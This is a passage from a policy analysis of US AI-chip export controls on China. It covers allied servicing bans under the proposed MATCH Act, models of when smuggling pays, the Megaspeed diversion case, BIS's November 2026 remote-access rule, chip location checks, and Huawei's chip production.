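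Servicing brings the allies a steady income, so they are tempted every year to continue it. It is also difficult to monitor, because customs officers can see a lithography machine leave the Netherlands, but an engineer based in Shanghai can repair one there without crossing a border.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both houses of Congress proposed to end the difference between American and allied rules. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would require BIS and the State Department to list the chipmaking equipment and Chinese factories covered within 60 days of enactment. Allied supplier countries would have until 150 days after enactment to adopt equivalent controls, including a ban on servicing. The administration could extend that deadline once, by up to 90 days, for a country taking concrete steps to comply.

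If a country had not complied by then, the Commerce Department would have to impose the controls on its companies directly. The department could lift these controls once the country adopted its own, but would have to reimpose them within 60 days of finding that the country had materially weakened its version. According to the office of Senator Kim, who is one of the sponsors, factories belonging to the Chinese companies CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC would lose all foreign equipment and servicing. The countrywide ban on key equipment exempts existing foreign-owned plants in China, which would protect Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC.

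Like the strategy in the repeated game, the bill would punish a country for a breach until it complies. Because the law would require this response, an ally could not hope that a future president would let a breach pass. The threat would work best against public changes, such as the repeal of a Dutch regulation. If Dutch officials merely stopped checking ASML's service visits, Washington might take years to find out.

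The deadlines are another weakness because they would give Chinese factories 150 days, or up to 240 with the extension, to stockpile machines and spare parts. The bill's drafters anticipated this, and would require officials who want an extension to explain what they have done to prevent stockpiling.

European governments have objected strongly to the MATCH Act. *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), from the Dutch technology news site IO+, reports that up to $9 billion in ASML sales is at risk. Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet People's Daily Online. A week earlier, his foreign minister said in Beijing that the Netherlands must make its own decisions on export controls.

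Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch position at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that European controls were effective and did not leak, but the American complaint is mainly about sales and servicing that European law allows. The ministers reportedly objected to American jurisdiction over European companies, and none threatened to lift existing controls.

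According to ChinaTalk, a repeat of the 1982 pipeline crisis is unlikely. Washington has negotiated with the Dutch and Japanese for years, whereas Reagan acted with little consultation. European leaders also saw the pipeline as vital to their energy security, while the MATCH Act mainly threatens the income of particular companies. These are good reasons to expect compliance, as is ASML's need for American parts. But the five countries that supported the Dutch have much less money at stake than the Netherlands, which suggests that they care about sovereignty as well as ASML's sales.

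The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the bill, and Congress tied the proposal to the annual defence bill. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said in December that the proposal was too broad and needed changes, which might delay it until the following year, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The Dutch trade minister was about to travel to Washington to argue against the proposal. IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reports that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, wanted Congress to pass the defence bill's export-control measures without delay.

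### Pax Silica

The Trump administration has also tried to attract allies with a looser arrangement, the Pax Silica declaration on semiconductor and AI supply chains, which it launched in Washington in December 2025. *Pax Silica*, an analysis by the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, lists the founding members as the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia. Taiwan and the EU had only guest status, although Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

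The declaration is not binding and contains no new chip policy. The Elcano Royal Institute reads it as a signal that Washington will distinguish between allies, which help build the supply chain, and clients, which only buy from it. Allies would get priority in a crisis and might also share in investments in mining, refining and manufacturing.

Pax Silica's members have promised nothing specific, so there is no breach to detect or punish, and the agreement does nothing to lower the profit from cheating. It could raise the profit from complying if the investments and priority supplies materialise. In the numerical example, raising that profit from 100 to 110 would reduce the required weight on the future from 0.60 to 0.40, or from 0.84 to 0.74 if detection takes three periods. The MATCH Act itself describes a diplomatic agreement, with positive incentives, as the most sustainable way to align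 controls.

### The condition for suppliers to stay

If a breach takes *n* periods to come to light, the controls hold only if *wⁿ* ≥ (*D* − *C*)/(*D* − *P*) for every indispensable supplier. Washington has concentrated on lowering *P* through threats, which are quick and need no budget. Better detection could also help meet the condition by reducing *n*, for example by requiring ASML and Tokyo Electron to report every service visit and spare part to their own governments, which would then share the records. The allies would still make their own export decisions, so the Dutch would probably accept such reporting more readily than American jurisdiction.

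The value of *w* depends heavily on whether allies expect the United States to keep its own controls. A law that bound the United States as well as its allies would reduce the allies' doubts. The MATCH Act would do this for chipmaking tools, but it would leave the president free to license finished chips.

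## Smuggling and rented computing power

Even if every supplier state kept to its controls, Chinese companies could still get frontier AI chips from private sellers. Some buy smuggled chips, while others rent chips that stay in data centres abroad, which American law generally allowed until November 2026. Both practices exist because Chinese buyers will pay more for computing power than buyers elsewhere, and both narrow the compute gap.

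### When smuggling pays

Suppose a smuggler buys servers worth *v* outside China and sells them there at a mark-up of *m*. A successful delivery earns a profit of *mv*. If officials seize the servers, the smuggler loses *v* and pays a fine of *F*. When the chance of being caught is *p*, smuggling pays on average if (1 − *p*)*mv* is greater than *p*(*v* + *F*), which is the same as:

*p* < *mv* / ((1 + *m*)*v* + *F*)

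With a 50% mark-up and no fine, smuggling pays as long as officials catch fewer than one shipment in three. A fine lowers that limit. Under the Export Control Reform Act, civil penalties for large shipments can reach twice the value of the transaction, so the last column assumes a fine of 2*v*:

| Mark-up | Smuggling pays below this chance of seizure, with no fine | With a fine of twice the goods' value |
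|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 14% |
| 100% | 50% | 25% |
| 200% | 67% | 40% |

Mark-ups in 2026 seem to have been near the bottom of this table. The Reuters source who described China's unofficial market in October put the price of a server with eight H200s at more than 6 million yuan (roughly $850,000). If the same server costs $300,000 to $400,000 elsewhere, the mark-up is about 110% to 180%. Officials would have to seize 52% to 64% of shipments to make smuggling unprofitable without fines, or 27% to 38% if they also collected the maximum penalty every time. They often could not collect it, because a front company may have no assets left when investigators find it.

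Smugglers probably charge high mark-ups because they can't get enough chips to meet demand, especially during a worldwide shortage, so high mark-ups do not show that enforcement is strict. If anyone could buy chips and smuggle them, competition would push the mark-up down until it just covered the risk. A mark-up of 150% would then mean that smugglers expected to lose 60% of their shipments, and nobody has reported seizures on that scale. Better enforcement would push prices up further and tempt people willing to take bigger risks, but fewer chips would arrive because some buyers would not pay the higher price.

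### How many chips have reached China

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the estimate relies largely on public reports of smuggling and on judgment about how much went unreported.

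Court cases provide better evidence, but of much smaller quantities. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips. Such cases give a minimum for total smuggling, since they include only smugglers whom investigators caught and prosecutors could charge.

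Journalists have found other shipments in business records. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried in The Straits Times, traced nearly 400 servers with restricted chips to data centres in Inner Mongolia, Shanghai and Anhui, or about 3,200 chips if each server held eight. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported purchases by universities that the US government had specifically restricted. Such records show that chips arrived but give little indication of the total.

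The largest estimate, from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, is that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity have ended up in China (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*). An eight-chip server draws roughly 10 to 14 kilowatts before cooling, so this would be about 860,000 to 1.2 million chips. If the estimate is right, smugglers have delivered about as many chips as BIS had licensed for China by May 2026, and far more than Nvidia had legally delivered.

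SemiAnalysis draws partly on private sources, but its public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. China reports importing servers worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan and in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia.

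The same customs category also covers ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that many of the servers must contain AI chips because of their prices. Shipments linked to Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 per unit in 2026, far more than an ordinary server costs. The argument is good because any ordinary servers in the mix would lower the average. Licensed H200s are an unlikely explanation, since the January 2026 rule allows them to be shipped to China only from the United States.

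However, the public figures support much less than 1.5 gigawatts. SemiAnalysis finds at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that is 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips, which would draw about 0.3 to 0.4 gigawatts. The rest would have to be chips from earlier years, chips that appear only in the firm's private data, or chips re-exported from the United States, which the firm believes is the largest source. There is good evidence that a few hundred thousand chips were smuggled. A million is possible, but that figure rests on data that outsiders cannot check.

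### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

The best-known suspected case of diversion is Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose links to Jensen Huang preceded his brief resignation from Nvidia. CNN, quoted in Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026), reported that it grew in three years from an inactive subsidiary of a Chinese gaming company into one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced American chips. In *The 'Red Flags' Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, Ganguly (2026) found corporate records connecting the company to past investment by the Chinese state.

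Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that Nvidia gave Megaspeed its approval within four days of the company's creation in 2023. Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg also reported that two Chinese firms had installed Blackwell chips, which BIS has never generally allowed into China, at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang.

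Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the chairman (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). This contrasts with his past remarks (CBS News, *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*, 2026). He explained that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which build them into servers and sell those to data centres and cloud companies, and that servers can go missing at several points along the way (Decoding Fox News, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, 2026).

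His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), says "no company alone can stop smuggling". It describes Fleet Intelligence, a new Nvidia tool for detecting diverted chips, and a new board committee on export controls. Huang also said he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that, as far as he knew, Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to customers it believed were diverting them.

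Nvidia's beliefs matter because many export violations depend on what the seller knew. Under American rules, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and officials can infer that awareness when a company deliberately avoids finding out. But such knowledge is difficult to prove, and Nvidia earns as much from a chip that ends up in Shanghai as from one that stays in Malaysia. A seller therefore has a commercial reason to stop asking questions once it has completed the required checks.

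Two sets of documents might settle what Nvidia knew about Megaspeed. One is the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia about Megaspeed, which a Republican senator has demanded, according to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026). The other is Nvidia's own list of customers it would not supply. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked about that list at the hearing, Huang answered that any bar on Megaspeed was not because of its ownership, according to Decoding Fox News's transcript of the third hour.

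Senators also questioned whether the government had wanted to know. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, cited reports that the Commerce Department had silenced investigators who were looking into Megaspeed. If the reports are true, more inspectors would not have helped in this case, because the department was holding them back. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has agreed to testify in public.

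### Why renting chips was legal

A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia can train the same models as one that owns the same chips in Shanghai. It pays to use the chips over the internet, so no chip crosses the Chinese border. The chance of seizure in the smuggling calculation is therefore zero, and renting to Chinese customers is profitable at any mark-up.

Export law dealt mainly with goods, software and technical information, but BIS treated computing power as a service. It took this position in an advisory opinion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy restricted chips after November 2023, but it could rent them from a Malaysian or American owner without one.

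The gap mattered more as the controls on sales tightened. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia could buy frontier chips for Chinese tenants, and banks would finance the data centres because the tenants had signed long contracts. Some of Megaspeed's business may have been legal rental of this kind, which is one reason its case is hard to judge from purchases alone.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

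BIS closed much of this gap with its interim final rule of 19 November 2026. Anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips must get a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. The rule does not ban renting itself, and BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

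"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure BIS uses for individual chips, according to Morrison Foerster. An H200 has slightly under 16,000, so a data centre can provide up to about 757 of them, or 94 full servers, without reaching the limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are about as fast at arithmetic as H200s. The same training would take around five months on 757 H200s. The limit therefore allows a company to train a model that was strong by 2024 standards, but not one that needs tens of thousands of chips.

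A provider cannot get around the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings, because BIS adds together data centres that share work and data. Data centres that do not share them could each stay below the limit. This arrangement is of little use for a large training run, because the chips must constantly exchange results, but it is much more useful for running finished models, since many copies can answer users independently.

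The licence requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it is difficult to police. A cluster can rank videos one week and train a language model the next, so a data centre operator would have to know what its tenant is computing to tell whether the exemption applies.

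The rule also requires a licence, whoever the eventual user is, to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies that are based in the United States or have an ultimate parent there do not need this licence if the exporter reports the shipment. An American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one can. Diversion is probably less likely when an American company keeps the chips, but the exemption gives American firms a commercial advantage over local ones.

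Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". A separate provision gives some shipments already on their way about a month to arrive. The rules apply immediately to new sales, but the 90-day window gives Chinese tenants time to finish training runs and move their data. Tenants can also use as much computing time as possible before the deadline and keep the models they train, although they cannot stockpile computing time as chipmakers stockpile memory.

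BIS also threatens to penalise countries that tolerate evasion. The penalties it lists are import restrictions, new licence requirements, a lower status in the American export control system, and bans on the people and companies involved. These threats target governments that quietly fail to enforce the rules, which is the kind of cheating that other members of a regime find hardest to detect.

### First effects and criticism

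Nvidia told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to hold deliveries to all five listed countries except Brazil, according to a Financial Times report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). Radar Digital's *Nvidia suspends server shipments to 4 countries, FT says* (2026) reports that banks suspended $500 million in credit for a project linked to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. SemiAnalysis heard that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips. It counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

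Lenders and suppliers reacted within days, long before BIS could have inspected anyone. A bank that finances a data centre for ten years needs to know that the tenant can keep paying, so even a small chance of losing the licence may lead the bank to withdraw the loan. The effect may fade if BIS starts granting licences. Some of the reaction may have come from confusion, since one cloud executive told the Financial Times that the government had given no guidance on how to apply.

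Lawyers at Morrison Foerster have raised a different objection, that the rule makes "significant but contestable" claims about whether earlier data centre deployments for Chinese companies were legal. Operators had relied on the 2009 opinion, and some may fight any attempt to punish them for doing so. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027.

BIS may also find the rule harder to apply because officials outside the bureau wrote it. The bureau still has to process applications, explain unclear terms and investigate violations.

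The rule leaves at least one large gap. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. A sale within the United States is not an export, so an export licence requirement does not apply.

The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to chips. BIS could then regulate rental contracts wherever the chips are and whenever the owner bought them, so it would no longer need to rely on threats of future restrictions to influence data centres that already have their chips. The bill does not specify how much access to allow, and BIS would still have to write and enforce the rules.

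### Inspectors and location checks

BIS has few people to do this work. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (Fist and Grunewald, 2023) noted that BIS had a single export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress has since shown more interest in funding the bureau, but the new rule adds to its work, because in five countries every company without an American parent now needs a licence for advanced chips.

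Inspections after delivery also deter less than seizures at a border. By the time an inspector finds an empty rack in Malaysia, the smuggler has delivered the servers and received the money. The smuggler loses only the fine, so smuggling is profitable whenever *pF* is less than *mv*. At mark-ups of 110% to 180% and a fine of twice the goods' value, authorities would have to find and punish 55% to 90% of cases to make smuggling unprofitable. Prison sentences can add to the deterrent, as can a ban on buying more chips, which matters most to a large company with a business to protect.

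Automatic location checks could find missing chips much faster. In one method, a computer at a known place sends a chip a coded question, and the chip answers using a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a smuggler can delay the answer but cannot make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. If a computer in Singapore receives the answer within 10 milliseconds of sending the question, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. That rules out southern China, which is nearly twice as far.

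This method proves a chip's location only if the chip responds. A slow response may come from a poor connection, and a chip that never responds may be broken, offline or in China. Officials would need a rule for chips that don't respond, such as requiring the owner to show the chip to an inspector within a week. They would also have to trust that nobody can copy the secret key. Location checks don't address renting, because a rented chip stays where its owner said it would be.

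The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent abroad (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The mechanism would have to verify reliably, as far as practicable, whether someone has diverted the chips. It could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, including periodic audits at the customer's site.

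Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that the department could choose periodic audits alone, and that owners who know when auditors are coming can prepare for them. This is a good objection, because an owner who can predict an audit may have the right number of servers in the building only on that day, while random visits could catch missing servers on any day. Rehman also thinks the one-year deadline is too long, given how fast AI is advancing, but officials could act sooner.

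In mid-November 2026, legislators were still negotiating the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defence bill, according to Rehman.

### How much leakage a regime can bear

A regime can survive some smuggling, as long as the compute gap stays above the level at which governments would give up the controls. Let *r* be the gap without leakage and *g* the lowest gap that governments would accept. If a share *ℓ* of the regime's compute leaks to the target, the gap stays at or above *g* as long as:

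*ℓ* ≤ (*r* − *g*) / (*r*(1 + *g*))

With the earlier invented figures, a gap of eight without leakage and a minimum of two, the regime can lose up to 25% of its compute before the gap falls below the minimum. That limit drops to 17% if the gap without leakage is four, and to 11% if it is three.

If even a small share of the regime's compute leaks, it can greatly increase the target's. Suppose the regime has chips drawing 30 gigawatts and China has equally efficient chips drawing 3, a ratio of 10 to 1. If 1.5 gigawatts of the regime's chips leak to China, the regime loses only 5% of its chips, but the ratio falls to 6.3 to 1. Nvidia could accurately report that it had accounted for 95% of its chips even though smuggling had cut the American lead by more than a third.

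Smuggled chips matter less over time because they become outdated. The regime therefore has to limit the share of each year's new chips that is smuggled. Rented chips count towards the same limit while Chinese companies use them, but a government can end that use by revoking a licence, which it cannot do with a smuggled server in Inner Mongolia.

The tolerable share also depends on the chips China can make itself. Every improvement in those chips lowers *r*, so enforcement that was good enough when Chinese companies had few alternatives may later be too weak, even if smuggling does not increase.

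## China's replacement of American chips

Huawei, a telecoms company that the United States put on its Entity List in 2019, makes most of the AI chips that Chinese companies design. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power of Chinese-designed chips, but that it will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish, and the lack of EUV machines limits how fast each one can be.

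### Chip design

Huawei's best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two pieces of silicon, or dies, of about 665 square millimetres each. Epoch AI's figures imply that it can do about 80% as much arithmetic as an H100. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis by the former Biden official McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed 60% as well as an H100 in practice.

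Huawei's Ascend 950 is slower than its predecessor, the 910C, and has about half the computing speed of an H100. Its two dies are about 400 square millimetres each. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, but SMIC is expected to make most of the 950's. Epoch AI thinks Huawei chose smaller dies because SMIC has trouble producing large ones. McGuire also sees the drop in speed as a sign of difficulties in Chinese factories.

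Huawei sells the 950 in two versions. The 950PR is for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic. The 950DT has faster memory for writing the answer.

| Chip | Available | 4-bit operations a second (quadrillions) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | Early 2026 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | Late 2026 | 2 | 4 |
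| Nvidia B300 | Already shipping | 13.5 | 8 |
| Nvidia Rubin | Second half of 2026 | 35 | 22 |

Epoch AI and McGuire both expect Nvidia's lead over Huawei per chip to reach about 17 times in 2027, but they relied on Huawei's old schedule. In September 2026, Huawei said that its next chip, the 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, and would do 4 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场*). Nvidia's Rubin would be about nine times as fast as the 960DT. The 960DT should also match Nvidia's H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, more than four years after the H100 began shipping.

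Epoch AI assumed that Huawei's 950DT would cost $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 $40,000. At those prices, the B300 would offer 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar and the same memory bandwidth per dollar. By September 2026, however, Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). At that price, a $40,000 B300 offers over six times as much arithmetic per dollar and almost twice as much bandwidth per dollar.

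Cambricon, a Beijing company and the most prominent of the smaller designers, hopes to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. JP Morgan analysts expected SMIC to supply it with only 300,000 to 350,000 large chips that year, compared with between 25,000 and 30,000 in 2025, as 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* reports.

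### Fabrication without EUV machines

SMIC prints its finest patterns with immersion scanners, which must expose the same layer several times to do what an EUV machine can do in fewer steps. The extra exposures take time and create more chances for defects. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030.

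Defects also ruin a larger share of large dies than of small ones. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same rate of defects per square millimetre, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with about 18% of dies the size of the 910C's and 35% of dies the size of the 950's. By shrinking its dies, Huawei would have roughly doubled the working silicon it gets from each wafer. The 70% is an assumption, since outsiders don't know SMIC's real yields.

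Production is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC. If engineers discover a fault at the end of the line, it may already affect months of production.

SMIC nevertheless seems to have enough capacity for Huawei's current needs. *Huawei Ascend production ramp* (2025), a digest of an analysis by SemiAnalysis, estimates that SMIC's advanced lines could process 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer holds about 140 dies of the 950's size. At a 35% yield, a million 950s would take about 3,300 wafers a month, or less than 6% of that capacity in 2026. Huawei is also adding two factories of its own.

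Huawei's past chip output is poor evidence of what SMIC can do, because much of it relied on dies made in Taiwan. Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. That is enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. Epoch AI says Huawei got around the controls by buying wafers through another company, Sophgo.

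### High-bandwidth memory

Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the controls of December 2024 took effect. A 910C uses eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million of them. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026, and estimates Huawei's output for the year from the memory available for each type of chip. The last column converts the units into H100-equivalents:

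| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

Chips with foreign HBM thus provide about 43% of the computing power Huawei will produce in 2026, and chips with Chinese HBM provide only about 14%. The 14% figure may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not said who made the memory it was shipping.

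CXMT is the main Chinese producer of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the number of wafers it starts for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Some of that memory will go to Huawei's Chinese competitors. In the meantime, the HBM shortage is pushing up chip prices across the industry. Huawei's quotes for the 950DT rose by 20% to 50% in two months, and Cambricon's quotes for its next chip rose by 20% to 30%.

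### Packaging and lithography

Packaging is one of China's strengths. Foreign chip companies have sent assembly work there for decades, and firms such as JCET have become very good at it. Huawei hopes to use this skill to make up for SMIC's larger transistors. Its technique, called LogicFolding, stacks two layers of circuits. Huawei is starting with phone chips in 2026 and plans to extend it to Ascend chips from 2030.

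American controls do not cover most of the machines for bonding the layers. Besi, a leading maker of them, earned 45% of its revenue in China in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 27% in the first half of the year. But stacking makes low yields worse, since both layers have to work. On Epoch AI's assumptions, about half of stacks made from two phone-sized dies would work, but only about 1% of those made from two 800-square-millimetre dies would. Nvidia is expected to start stacking circuits in 2028, with much smaller transistors.

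A Chinese EUV machine would change these prospects more than anything else. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* mentions reports that Huawei was testing a prototype and wanted to make 5-nanometre chips with it by 2026, with volume production in 2027. Epoch AI doubts that China will have such machines before 2030. Huawei's published plans support Epoch AI's view. The company plans to spend the rest of the decade learning to stack older circuits, which it would have less reason to do if it expected EUV machines in 2027. But CSIS warns that China has good reason to hide a breakthrough, and thinks the United States might learn of one only a year or two later.

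### Clusters

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. On paper, its CloudMatrix 384 system has about as much computing power as 300 H100s, so it can compete with an Nvidia rack of 72 newer chips. Huawei has installed more than 1,000 systems built from the 910C, according to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), a report on the company's annual conference. If each contained 384 chips, they used almost half as many chips as Huawei made in 2025.

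The newer systems are larger but have the same weakness. In July 2026 Huawei showed an Atlas 950 with 1,024 chips that could do 2 quintillion 4-bit operations a second (董, 2026, *华为全联接大会*). Nvidia's Rubin rack can do about 2.5 quintillion with 72 chips. Huawei had announced a version of the Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips for the end of the year. It has since launched the Atlas 960E, which links up to 4,096 of its next-generation chips and does 16 quintillion operations a second, about as many as six Rubin racks (Huawei, 2026).

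These comparisons leave out communication between chips. In an Nvidia rack, all 72 chips can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei's largest systems cannot do this, because traffic between distant chips has to share links. Huawei's systems should work best with models that divide their work among many small "expert" networks, because these networks exchange short messages.

Huawei says its new connections let training use 35% of a 100,000-chip cluster's theoretical speed, up from 20%. That would be a 1.75-fold gain, but 财经网 reports a 2.75-fold gain from a Huawei simulation of a similar cluster. Epoch AI finds too little evidence from real workloads to assume that bigger systems make up for weaker chips.

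### Software and models

CANN, Huawei's alternative to CUDA, dates from 2018 but is still much harder to use. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei has had more success with its own models. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra, which has 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 Ascend chips.

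Running finished models is easier, and Chinese companies are moving more of this work to domestic chips. DeepSeek has tailored a model to Huawei's products and plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. That is half the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. On paper, 160,000 of them would match the computing power of about 80,000 H100s, less than a third of McGuire's figure for xAI's data centre in Memphis, the largest in operation at the end of 2025. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still train mostly on Nvidia chips, according to the same story.

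CANN could improve quickly if more developers have to use it. They would find its faults and send Huawei fixes, as American AI companies have long done for Nvidia. Huawei has published much of the code and says that 61% of CANN's developers now work outside the company. The 950 can also run programs written in a style closer to CUDA's, which should make existing code easier to adapt.

### How many chips China makes

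Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips. McGuire cites a Commerce Department figure of 200,000 for all of China, and a figure of 300,000 to 400,000 from people who knew Huawei's plans. SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, and Epoch AI estimated 800,000. The highest figures include chips with TSMC dies and Korean memory. Some lower estimates assume that a memory shortage would leave many dies unfinished.

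Forecasts for 2026 also use different units. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, another Bloomberg story, reported a plan for up to 1.6 million dies, including some that Huawei already had in stock. At two dies per chip, that is enough for up to 800,000 chips. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.5 million finished chips, which matches what Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal.

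Nvidia's output in 2026 is equivalent to 23 million H100s and Huawei's to 880,000, a ratio of 26 to 1 in computing power. If Huawei accounts for 80% of Chinese output, all Chinese designers together produce about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which reduces the ratio to 21 to 1. The ratio of all non-Chinese to all Chinese output is higher than that, because Nvidia isn't the only supplier outside China.

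The gap in chips already installed is much smaller. CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, including about 2.7 million that Nvidia could legally sell there at the time. The projection assumed large deliveries of the H20, which Beijing later discouraged. It also counts weak and strong chips equally and leaves out smuggled chips. Still, the chips a country has already bought can support it for several years after its supply falls behind.

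CSIS argued that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one leading developer. It thought China could already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips, but would struggle once a single model needed millions.

### Whether controls speed up self-reliance

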